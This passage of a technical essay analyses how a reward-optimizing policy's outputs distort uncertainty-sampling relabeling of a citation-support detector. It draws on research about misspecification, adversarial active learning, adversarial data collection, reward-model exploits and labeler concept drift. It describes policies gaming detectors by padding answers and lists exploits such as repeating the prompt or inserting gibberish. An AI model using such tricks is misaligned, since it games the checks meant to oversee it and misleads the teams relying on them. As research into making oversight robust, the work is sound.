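When the detector outputs a single score, integrating the right-hand side gives the equivalent loss. With several outputs, such a function may not exist.

For the logistic loss with a hard query band, the equivalent loss is logistic inside the band and flat outside it. A confident error falls outside the band, where its loss is high but has no slope, so it has no influence on the parameters. Softer rules reduce its influence without removing it. Suppose two unsupported answers score 0.95 and 0.5. Under random labeling, each answer's influence on the detector's log-odds is proportional to its score, so the confident error has almost twice the influence of the borderline one. If the rule labels answers in proportion to their least confidence, which is 0.05 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the relative influences become $0.95 \times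 0.05 \approx 0.048$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The confident error then has about a fifth of the influence of the borderline one.

Liu and Li analyze a detector that takes one gradient step per label, whereas Mussmann and Liang refit it completely. Their result also covers a fixed pool, which is closer to the relabeling loop than a stream is. If the rule picks examples from the pool with probability proportional to uncertainty, the average step follows the gradient of the equivalent loss averaged over the pool. Liu and Li checked the stream version by simulation on four clusters like those of Mussmann and Liang. After ten million examples, uncertainty sampling reached the boundary that minimizes the equivalent loss, which differs from the one that minimizes the original loss.

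Selective labeling does not change the best prediction for any single input. Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer with input $x$ is supported, and let $q$ now be the detector's prediction for it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Liu and Li find

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell \mid x] = U(q)\,\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)} .$$

When $U$ is positive, the right-hand side is zero only at $q=p$. A detector that could set its prediction separately for every input would therefore learn the correct probabilities under any such selection rule. Real detectors use the same parameters for many inputs, so improving the fit on one kind of answer can worsen it on another. The selection rule then affects which kind gets the better fit.

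### When the pool contains the policy's answers

Neither paper considers a policy. Both average over whatever distribution supplies the unlabeled examples, however, so the consequence for the relabeling loop follows by substitution. If the pool has policy share $\varepsilon$, its misclassification rate is

$$Z_{\text{pool}}(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,Z_{\text{nat}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,Z_{\text{pol}}(\theta).$$

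Uncertainty sampling then reduces a blurred version of $Z_{\text{pool}}$, and errors on the policy's answers become part of what the detector minimizes.

The weight on the policy's answers is $\varepsilon$, their share of the pool, rather than their much larger share of the band. Even when the policy has produced only 5% of the pool, its answers can have a large effect on where the boundary should go, because the best place for it depends on the answers nearby, and the policy may have produced most of those.

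A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose the detector receives only a score $x$ between 0 and 1 for each answer, and passes the answer if $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Natural answers have scores spread uniformly over $[0,1]$ and are supported exactly when $x > 0.5$, so a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors on them. The policy has learned to pad its answers, which have scores spread uniformly over $[0.5,0.7]$ and are all unsupported.

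For a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, the detector wrongly rejects the supported natural answers between 0.5 and $t$, and wrongly passes the padded answers between $t$ and 0.7. Its error rate on the pool is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(t-0.5) + \varepsilon\,\frac{0.7-t}{0.2},$$

which has slope $1-6\varepsilon$ in $t$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6, the slope is positive and the best threshold is 0.5. Above 1/6, the slope is negative and the best threshold is 0.7. Nothing in between is ever best, except that all these thresholds tie at exactly 1/6. Within a narrow band between 0.5 and 0.7, the policy share is $5\varepsilon/(1+4\varepsilon)$, which passes one half at the same point.

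| Policy share of pool | Policy share of a band between 0.5 and 0.7 | Best threshold | Error rate on pool | Supported natural answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 36% | 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 56% | 0.7 | 16% | 40% |
| 50% | 83% | 0.7 | 10% | 40% |

At a policy share of 20%, moving the threshold lowers the error rate on the pool from 20% to 16%. On natural answers, it raises the error rate from zero to 20%, because the detector now rejects 40% of the supported ones. All the labels are correct and the training has worked as intended. A team that measured accuracy on the pool would see an improvement.

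Uncertainty sampling with a band of finite width gives nearly the same result. If the rule queries every answer within 0.05 of the current threshold, the threshold stops moving when the band contains equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. This happens at about 0.52 with a 10% policy share and 0.67 with a 20% share. No local minimum stops the threshold earlier, since unsupported answers outnumber supported ones at every point between 0.5 and 0.7 once the share passes 1/6.

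The jump would also occur if the team labeled the pool at random and chose the threshold with the fewest errors. The policy's answers in the pool cause the jump, so a better estimate of the pool's error rate will not prevent it. Uncertainty sampling changes which answers the team labels. If the policy produced 20% of the pool, over half the labels from a band between 0.5 and 0.7 would go to padded answers, compared with a fifth under random labeling.

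The critical share of 1/6 is specific to the example. The policy's answers outnumber the natural ones at a given score when $\varepsilon\,p_{\text{pol}}(x) > (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{nat}}(x)$, so a policy with more concentrated outputs needs a smaller share of the pool. If the padded answers all fell between 0.5 and 0.55, a share of just under 5% would move the threshold, but only to 0.55, and the detector would reject 10% of the supported natural answers. Real outputs are less regular, and some padded answers are supported, which would make the change smaller or more gradual.

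If the detector only ever scores a mix of answers like the pool, the new threshold of 0.7 is the better choice. It becomes a mistake when the team applies the detector to answers from staff, or from a new policy that doesn't pad, and still reads a pass as "supported by its sources".

### Detectors that cannot represent the concept

The threshold moves because $x$ does not distinguish padded answers from natural ones. At $x = 0.6$, every natural answer is supported, but in a pool with a 20% policy share, only 44% of all answers with that score are supported. No single prediction at 0.6 can be right for both kinds. The detector in the example is *misspecified*, meaning it cannot represent the true concept exactly, whatever data it is trained on.

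Statisticians study this as *covariate shift*, where the training and test inputs have different distributions but each input keeps the same correct label. The relabeling loop fits this description if the input is the full answer and its sources, because adding a policy to the pool does not change whether a given answer is supported. It does not fit if the input is only $x$, because the fraction of supported answers at $x=0.6$ has changed.

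When a model is misspecified, its fit can depend on where the training data lie. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ and the model can only fit straight lines. The best line has a slope of 1 for points spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 for points spread evenly between 1 and 2. More data from either range will not remove this difference. A model that can fit parabolas recovers the same curve from both ranges.

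Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both simple linear models and very flexible ones. With enough data, the fitted model converges to the best available approximation of the truth for the distribution of the training inputs. If the model can represent the truth, that approximation is the truth, and the training distribution does not matter. Otherwise, even a flexible model generally converges to something other than the best approximation for the test inputs, unless the team weights the examples to correct for the difference. Shimodaira had shown this for simpler models in 2000.

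Gogolashvili and colleagues write that extra capacity moves a model closer to the well-specified case. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which giving more weight to some classes of training examples affected a neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. Extra capacity cannot make up for missing information, however, so a citation detector with billions of parameters that never sees the cited documents may be as limited as the one that sees only $x$.

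Misspecification affects active learning twice, because the same flawed model chooses the examples and then learns from them. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyze the resulting error for models that predict a number. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best model available for the test distribution, and $\hat f$ the model that training produces. The expected squared error on test examples is then

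$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-f^*)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f-f^*)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\bigr] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\bigr].$$

The choice of training data cannot change $\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^*)^2]$, the error of the best available model, but it does affect how far the trained model ends up from that model, and in which direction. Suppose the true value for some answer is 0.6 and the best available model predicts 0.7. A trained model that predicts 0.65 has a squared error of 0.0025, while one that predicts 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0225, nine times as large, even though both are equally far from the best model. A skewed training set can therefore help a misspecified detector if it offsets the detector's bias, which may be part of why uncertainty sampling sometimes beats training on all the data. When a policy is optimizing against the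 detector, the labeled examples near the boundary come from whatever answers the detector currently rewards, and there is no particular reason to expect them to offset its bias on natural examples.

The paper also bounds the error by a quantity that grows with the largest ratio of an input's test density to its training density. If some kind of natural answer is ten times as common in use as in the labeled set, this ratio is at least ten. With a hard query band, some natural answers have no chance of entering the new labels, so the ratio is infinite. Keeping earlier labels in the training set can make it finite. The analysis assumes that the training inputs come from a fixed distribution. The selection method it aims to improve maximizes expected information, which is related to uncertainty sampling but not identical.

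### When the skew does no lasting harm

The conflict in the constructed example disappears if the detector also takes as input whether an answer is padded. The rule "pass if $x > 0.5$ and the answer is not padded" makes no errors on natural or policy-made answers. It therefore minimizes the error rate whatever share of the pool comes from the policy, and a pool of mostly policy-made answers no longer moves the threshold for natural answers.

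The labels must still be correct, and the labeled set must contain both kinds of answers. If labelers passed the padded answers, the detector would learn to pass them too. If the set contained only padded answers, a detector that rejected everything would fit it perfectly. The natural examples must also fall on both sides of 0.5, or the labels would not determine where the threshold should be.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show how much coverage matters. They prove that when a parametric model can represent the truth, ordinary training on the shifted data is optimal up to a constant factor, so no cleverer method does much better. With $n$ labels, the excess error on the target distribution is at most of the order of

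$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\bigr)}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much a labeled example reveals about each of the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much each parameter matters on the target distribution. The bound becomes large if the target depends on a parameter about which the labeled examples reveal very little.

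Suppose the detector uses separate parameters for padded and unpadded answers, and 90% of its labels go to padded ones. If the remaining 10% are typical natural answers, the trace is ten times what it would be with natural labels only. A thousand labels give the detector as much information about natural answers as a hundred natural labels would. The skew wastes labels in this case, but the detector still converges to the right concept. The theorem applies to the relabeling loop only approximately, because it assumes independent draws from a fixed source, while uncertainty sampling uses earlier labels to choose later ones. The theorem also fails for misspecified models, where ordinary training is no longer optimal.

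### An experiment with points placed on the boundary

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested what happens when an attacker deliberately fills the query band. They were responding to an attack described by a different group, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*. The 2014 paper argued that security systems need constant relabeling to keep up with attackers and that active learning adds weaknesses of its own. In its attack, the adversary added examples near the current boundary, choosing those that would reduce accuracy the most once labeled. According to Miller, Hu and colleagues, this attack appears to depend on the labeler mislabeling some of these examples, although the description is not entirely clear. It also assumed that the attacker knew the true data distribution. Miller, Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether an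 attack could work with correct labels and without that knowledge.

A linear classifier trained on ten labeled examples requested more labels one at a time from a pool of 190. The attacker knew the data and the current boundary. Before each query, the attacker projected every example in the training pool onto the boundary, where the classifier was most uncertain, and added the projected example whose label would help the classifier least. Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's example every time. The labels always agreed with a good reference classifier. The researchers measured error on a separate test set with no injected examples and averaged the results over ten trials.

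On a two-dimensional problem with two overlapping round clusters, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 queries. The classifier then recovered and reached a good boundary. Once it was nearly right, the injected points lay close to the correct boundary and may have helped refine it.

The second problem was to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixel values. Some of the injected images looked like a five and a six superimposed. Uncertainty sampling was the best strategy without the attack and the worst with it. The attack also delayed learning for much longer than it did in the two-dimensional problem.

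In both problems, the reference labels were consistent and a straight boundary could represent them exactly. Theory predicts a delay but no permanent damage in this case, and the two-dimensional result agrees. The longer delay on the digits is also plausible, because a classifier with 784 weights needs labels that cover many more directions, and injected points that reveal little leave most of those directions uncertain. The experiment gives no evidence about misspecified detectors, for which the constructed example predicts a lasting shift.

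The learner countered the attack by mixing query rules. At each step, it used uncertainty sampling with probability $1-p$ and otherwise chose either at random or by the expected benefit of the label. Under attack, accuracy improved as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the attack, these mixtures all performed about equally well, so the protection sacrificed little performance. Choosing by expected benefit alone reduced error fastest at the start, but it picked too many examples from one class and settled on a worse boundary. Purely random selection resisted the attack, but it was less accurate than the mixtures in two dimensions and did poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

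The attacker deliberately placed uninformative points exactly on the boundary, whereas an optimizing policy is trained for reward and its outputs land near the boundary only under some reward schemes. A policy also produces many outputs per round, and they tend to share a trick such as padding, so labeling them can reveal a lot about that trick. Mixing in random queries adds natural examples only in proportion to their share of the pool, so if the policy produced nearly all of the pool, random queries will mostly return its outputs too.

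## How labels near the boundary can teach the wrong feature

Uncertainty sampling finds examples that are borderline on whatever feature the detector already uses. Labels on these examples show where the boundary should go along that feature, but they may reveal little about whether the team wanted the detector to use a different one. If a policy wrote many of the examples, its writing habits become another feature that predicts the labels. The detector can then learn to spot the policy's style instead of the unsupported claims the team wanted it to find.

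### The tank classifier

*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, retells an old machine-learning fable about a neural network meant to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The labels fit at least three concepts (tanks, sunny weather and bright pictures). A person who noticed this could ask which one the labeler meant, or produce new pictures that fit only some of them.

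Boundary queries are a poor substitute for that question. Brightness is a simple feature, so a detector will probably learn it first, and its uncertain cases will be pictures of intermediate brightness. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that generates its own queries, all random pixels of intermediate brightness. The user doesn't understand why the system is showing these images and labels them all "not tanks". The system then learns that only very bright pictures count as tanks.

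With a pool of real photographs, the result depends on what the half-lit ones contain. If some show tanks and others don't, brightness cannot explain the labels, and a detector that can represent tanks will start to use them. If none show tanks, the labels only raise the brightness threshold. The most useful picture would be a tank on a very dark day, but the detector confidently scores that as "no tank" and so never queries it. Boundary labels can therefore correct a wrong feature, provided the right feature happens to vary among the borderline examples.

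### When the policy's style predicts the label

In the citation case, suppose the policy opens every answer with a one-sentence summary and ends it with a list of references. Some staff members write this way too. Let the detector's log-odds that an answer is supported be

$$L = a + w_R R + w_S S ,$$

where $R=1$ if the answer has many references, $S=1$ if it has the policy's style, and $a$ covers everything else. Before relabeling, $w_R=2$ and $w_S=0$. A typical policy-made answer has both features and $a=-2$, so its log-odds are 0 and it goes to a labeler with a score of 0.5. Labelers find that only 12% of such answers are supported, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2. To fit this, retraining has to lower $w_R+w_S$ from 2 to 0. The team would like $w_R$ to fall to 0 and $w_S$ to stay there.

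If every answer in the new batch has both features or neither, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent updates each weight by adding up the detector's errors on the answers with that feature. Both features appear in the same answers here, so both weights change by the same amount and $w_R-w_S$ stays at 2. Training from the old weights therefore ends with $w_R=1$ and $w_S=-1$.

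Refitting on the old labels as well can make this worse. In the original labeled set, answers with many references were mostly supported, and hardly any had the policy's style. Those labels keep $w_R$ near 2, so $w_S$ has to fall to about −2.

| Answer | Score the team wants | New labels only | Old and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical policy-made answer ($a=-2$) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Supported, policy's style, few references ($a=0.8$) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
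| Unsupported, other style, many references ($a=-0.8$) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Both retrained detectors reject an honest answer because it resembles the policy's answers, and both pass a padded answer because it doesn't. They score the policy's typical answers exactly as the team wants, so a test on those answers would not reveal the problem, although a test on another policy's outputs could. The detector retrained on only the new labels scores the two misjudged answers close to 0.5, so the next batch of queries might include answers like them if the pool has any. The detector retrained on both old and new labels scores them well outside the query band.

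The example is constructed, and a real detector has far more than two features to choose from. But style is likely to be easy to learn because it shows up throughout the text, while learning that a reference is irrelevant requires comparing the cited document with the claim.

### Clusters that queries never reach

The detector may never correct a wrong feature if the examples that would expose it lie far from the boundary. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) gave the original version of the one-dimensional example in which a detector never queries a small group that its starting sample missed. They point out that even infinitely many labels would not fix this, and they expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more places a group could be missed. For the citation detector, the group might be staff answers in the policy's style,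 which retraining has pushed down to 0.23.

Dasgupta and Hsu propose choosing queries by cluster. Their algorithm first arranges the unlabeled examples in a tree of nested clusters, then labels random examples from the current clusters. When a cluster turns out to have mixed labels and its subclusters look purer, the algorithm splits it. It can also query less from clusters that already look pure. If the data divide into $m$ nearly pure clusters, the number of labels it needs to label almost everything correctly is roughly proportional to $m$.

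They also describe a case where the adaptive version does worse than random sampling. Half the data lie in a cluster with 5% minority labels, which further splitting could fix, and the other half lie in a cluster with evenly mixed labels, which no splitting improves. The algorithm makes about ten times as many queries in the second cluster and gains nothing there. A set of policy-generated answers whose labels really are split would use up queries in the same way.

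In his survey, Dasgupta describes another method that keeps every rule that still fits the labels and requests a label whenever two of those rules disagree. In the one-dimensional example, every threshold between the two large groups remains possible, so the method cannot miss the small groups between them. Applied to the tank pictures, it would keep both the "bright" and "contains a tank" rules and request a label for a dim picture of a tank, which is much closer to asking which concept the labeler meant.

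The method works only if the set contains the right rule. A committee of neural networks only roughly approximates the full set, and if brightness is the easiest feature to learn, every member may use it. The method also saves fewer labels when no rule fits perfectly. If the best rule errs on a fraction $\nu$ of examples, then in the worst case getting within $\epsilon$ of it takes on the order of $d\nu^2/\epsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ measures how rich the set of rules is.

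Arbital suggests looking directly for a rival concept. A team could block the feature the detector has learned and see whether training finds another that fits the labels. Or it could generate examples of the learned concept and check whether a second classifier can distinguish them from the real positive examples. A policy that optimizes the detector's score already generates such examples. If a classifier easily separates the policy's highest-scoring answers from answers known to be supported, the detector has probably missed something, although the classifier may only be detecting a difference in style.

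### Data that people wrote to fool a model

The nearest controlled evidence comes from adversarial data collection, in which people write examples that a model gets wrong and researchers then train on them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a large study of this method, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Workers read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to try to fool a language model called BERT, to try to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. Everyone received 75 cents per passage, and workers trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

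Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions that group wrote. The third came from workers who had no model. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers after they trained a third model, RoBERTa, on each set.

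| Training questions | Test written to fool RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA | TextbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| Random draw from the same group | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Written without a model | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 35.6 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests that other people had built adversarially, including DROP, a benchmark that requires numerical reasoning. It mostly hurt on other tests. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on standard questions rather than adversarial ones, and by more than 10 percentage points on 6 of those 9.

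The first two rows are especially relevant to query selection because the same group of people wrote both sets of questions. For all three models the researchers trained, keeping only the questions that fooled BERT gave a lower average score on all 12 outside datasets than the random draw did. Bad labels may explain some of this, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong if a worker highlights the wrong text, and other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. But the result also fits the idea that selecting questions one model gets wrong leaves a less representative training set.

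The questions had shifted toward BERT's weaknesses. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the standard ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 587. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good at dates and people, so workers learned to avoid them. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 ordinary ones narrowed the gap on several datasets but did not always remove it. On a dataset called SearchQA, BERT scored 11.3% with the ordinary questions alone, 8.7% with the adversarial questions added, and 13.6% with standard ones added instead.

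### What happened over 20 rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected data against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected data over 20 rounds and updated the model between rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs from old books and wrote sentences that did or did not follow from it. One group worked without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. At least three other workers labeled each sentence, and the researchers discarded those without strong agreement.

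The researchers and five other specialists wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the standard data produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the standard model, which implies that the standard model reached about 79%. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The adversarial data also offered fewer shortcuts. A model given the sentences without their paragraphs could guess 75.4% of the labels in the standard data and 69.7% in the third group's.

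Several differences between the studies could explain why one found losses and the other gains:

- **Coverage:** Wallace and colleagues ended up with around 700 examples per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage. With so many attempts on so little text, workers probably ran out of the obvious tricks and covered much of what the test could contain.
- **Updating:** Retraining the model took away tricks that had stopped working and pushed workers to find new ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, since data written against the fixed model also beat the standard data by round 20.
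- **Tests:** Kaushik and colleagues saw most of their losses on other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, all three groups' data gave about the same accuracy as the starting model.
- **Label checks:** Wallace and colleagues had every sentence relabeled, which removes many of the cases where a model only appears to be wrong.

The later study therefore shows that adversarial data can eventually teach a concept well within a small domain, but it found no improvement outside that domain. It also doesn't establish whether 20 rounds would have removed the losses that Kaushik and colleagues saw.

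People, not an optimized policy, wrote the examples in both studies. A hundred workers have many different ideas and can drop a trick when it stops working. A policy tends to reuse the same trick, so its examples are likely to be less varied and to share a recognizable style. The workers also aimed for outright errors, whereas uncertainty sampling selects examples with scores near the boundary. These differences suggest that the gains over 20 rounds may not carry over to policy-written examples, though neither experiment tests this.

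### A policy in place of the writers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a trained policy, a language model, to produce the hard examples. They rewarded it for answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They kept an answer if the first model scored it above its average for ordinary responses and the two models' scores were unusually far apart. They added each kept answer to the training data as the rejected response in a pair, with an ordinary response of above-average score as the preferred one. Nobody labeled these pairs, because the method assumes that the policy's answer is worse.

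This setup is close to the conditions for a style shortcut because the policy's answers always lose, so any habit they share predicts rejection perfectly. Against three large existing reward models, the policy found exploits such as repeating the prompt, inserting gibberish into a long answer and leaving out punctuation. A detector could learn from the missing punctuation that unpunctuated answers are bad, which is mostly harmless. A shared habit that also appeared in good answers would be more of a problem.

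Training on adversarial pairs did little overall harm on examples that no policy had optimized. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat questions but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat, a small version of the trade-off in the question-answering study. Policies could also train against the new reward models for two to three times as many steps before the policies' quality declined. But adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the adversarial answers are not very diverse.

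Their experiment combines a trained policy with a separate test on other examples. But they select examples by disagreement among high-scoring answers, so the examples are closer to confident errors than to boundary queries. RewardBench also doesn't specifically test good answers that share the adversarial policy's habits.

### Whether a borderline case has a right answer

All of this assumes that each example has a correct label. A photograph either contains a tank or doesn't, and an unrelated document doesn't support a claim. The correct label is less clear when an answer combines facts from two documents and draws a conclusion that neither states. The wording "supported by its sources" doesn't settle whether that conclusion counts as supported, and the team may never have considered the question before the policy started writing such answers.

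Alignment researchers have debated a more general form of this problem under the name *automated ontology identification*. This is a hypothetical method that would learn a concept from people's answers in easy cases, locate it inside a predictive model and use it to answer cases that people cannot judge. If the method never produced a false "yes" and could always settle at least one new case, a team could keep adding the new cases to the training data and gradually extend the concept from a narrow set of easy answers to every possible case.

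The researchers found this conclusion implausible because they think that how a concept extends to unfamiliar situations depends on what people want it for. In their example, a plan turns an object into its mirror image, down to its molecules. The owner of a diamond in a vault would still consider the mirror-image version to be the diamond. A mirror-image dog would look healthy but starve, because it could not digest any food on Earth. Answers to easy questions about ordinary diamonds and dogs would not show why the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

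Critics replied that the argument wrongly assumes a true boundary covering every case, which would mean someone has in effect already decided all the labels. They saw no need for that assumption, since a detector could answer the clear cases and report the rest as ambiguous. A planning system could then look for plans that clearly satisfy the concept. The argument's defenders answered that recognizing when a case is ambiguous also depends on people's purposes, but acknowledged that they had no proof that such a method is impossible.

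The critics' position seems more useful for relabeling, because a concept can have many clear cases without having an answer for every case. If labelers have to choose between "supported" and "unsupported" for the answer that combines two documents, they will adopt some convention, and the detector will learn it as if it were part of the concept. A third label for ambiguous cases would keep the convention out of the training data. It would also let the team withhold reward from such answers, which would reduce the policy's incentive to produce them. However, some of these answers may be exactly what users want from a research assistant. Whether to reward those depends on what the assistant is for, and collecting more labels under the original wording cannot settle that.

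## How people and AI judges label policy-made borderline cases

A label depends partly on what the labeler has seen before. The same answer from the research assistant might be labeled "supported" after a run of bad answers but not after a run of good ones, even though the written definition hasn't changed. Uncertainty sampling determines which answers labelers see, and the policy shapes how those answers look, so both can bias the labels the detector trains on.

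### How a category widens when its members become rare

When instances of a category become rare, people may start including cases they used to leave out. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, which reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue side of the range. For the other, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had not changed.

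| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with instructions to stay consistent and, for some, a $10 bonus for the five most consistent | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots fell to 6% gradually or all at once | Widened either way |
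| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

In the third experiment, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller for people who could win the bonus than for people with no special instructions. Telling people to be consistent, without offering the bonus, did not reduce it.

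The seventh experiment is closest to labeling text. Participants played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

### Where the effect reverses or disappears

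People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to make the opposite mistake and miss them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can determine which mistake people make. They analyzed the judgments of 51 people who saw the share of blue dots fall from 50% to 10%. Once blue became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if the program told them after each dot whether they were right, and more if it didn't.

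Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more. They suggest that people with feedback become stricter because they notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people without feedback widened the category only if they had not already done the task with feedback.

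The widening is harder to find with realistic material. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people on a medical image labeling app judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. With feedback, they were stricter when melanomas made up 20% of the images than when they made up 50%. Without feedback, the difference was slightly reversed but not statistically significant. The threshold people learned with feedback carried over into their next block of 80 images, and this effect did not weaken significantly when more time passed between the blocks. Labelers may therefore bring a threshold from one job to another.

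*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found a similar pattern in novices and medical professionals looking for abnormal blood cells. Both groups became stricter with feedback and showed no significant change without it. According to the paper's review, the widening is most reliable when people get no feedback, do not know how common the category is and lack a clear standard for it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that in several applied search tasks, withholding feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them looser. However, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports more false alarms without feedback even in a task with a clear standard, searching for a rare letter T among Ls.

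Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect holds across domains, because it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They suggest that it may depend on learned social expectations. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, reran the study of women's bodies in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. It attributes the null result mainly to a design that rarely showed the bodies people found ambiguous, so the result is only weak evidence against the effect.

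### What labelers might do with only the query band

Applying these findings to labelers who see only the query band is an inference. None of the experiments removed every clear case, and none used examples that a classifier had selected or a policy had written.

One explanation of the effect, range-frequency theory, does make a prediction for this situation. It holds that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) found that the theory could predict the size and timing of the shift in color judgments. With equal weights, which is a simplification, the judgment is

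$$J(x) = \tfrac12\,\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}} + \tfrac12\,F(x),$$

where $F(x)$ is the fraction of cases that fall below $x$. Let $x$ be how well an answer's sources really support it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a labeler passes an answer when $J$ is above 0.5, and the answers are spread evenly over the range shown except in the last row.

| Answers the labeler sees | Predicted threshold | Effect on "supported" |
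|---|---|---|
| All, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | None |
| No clear positives (0 to 0.6) | 0.30 | Widens |
| No clear negatives (0.4 to 1) | 0.70 | Narrows |
| Neither (0.4 to 0.6) | 0.50 | None |
| Neither, with 80% of answers below 0.5 | 0.48 | Widens slightly |

Mediocre answers look good to labelers when there are no clear positives to compare them with, and bad when there are no clear negatives. If both disappear evenly, labelers keep the same threshold, but small differences look large to them. They then judge an answer at 0.58 as they would judge one at 0.90 in the full set, so they may feel sure about cases that are close.

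The query band selects answers by the detector's score, which may differ greatly from their real quality. In the earlier style example, only 12% of the policy's typical borderline answers were supported. Labelers who saw mostly such answers would rarely see a supported one. The theory predicts that without feedback they would widen their definition of "supported" and pass more of the policy's answers. With regular feedback, they might become stricter instead.

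How far the threshold moves probably depends on how much the definition leaves to judgment. A labeler who opens a cited document and finds nothing relevant has little reason to compare the answer with others, but an answer that draws a conclusion from two documents requires more judgment. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 experiment by Levari in which extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift, so including some very clear positives might help.

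The order of cases may also affect how they are labeled. In *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* (2023), people's judgments of skin lesions depended on the images they had just seen, even though they received feedback.

### When the policy learns to persuade labelers

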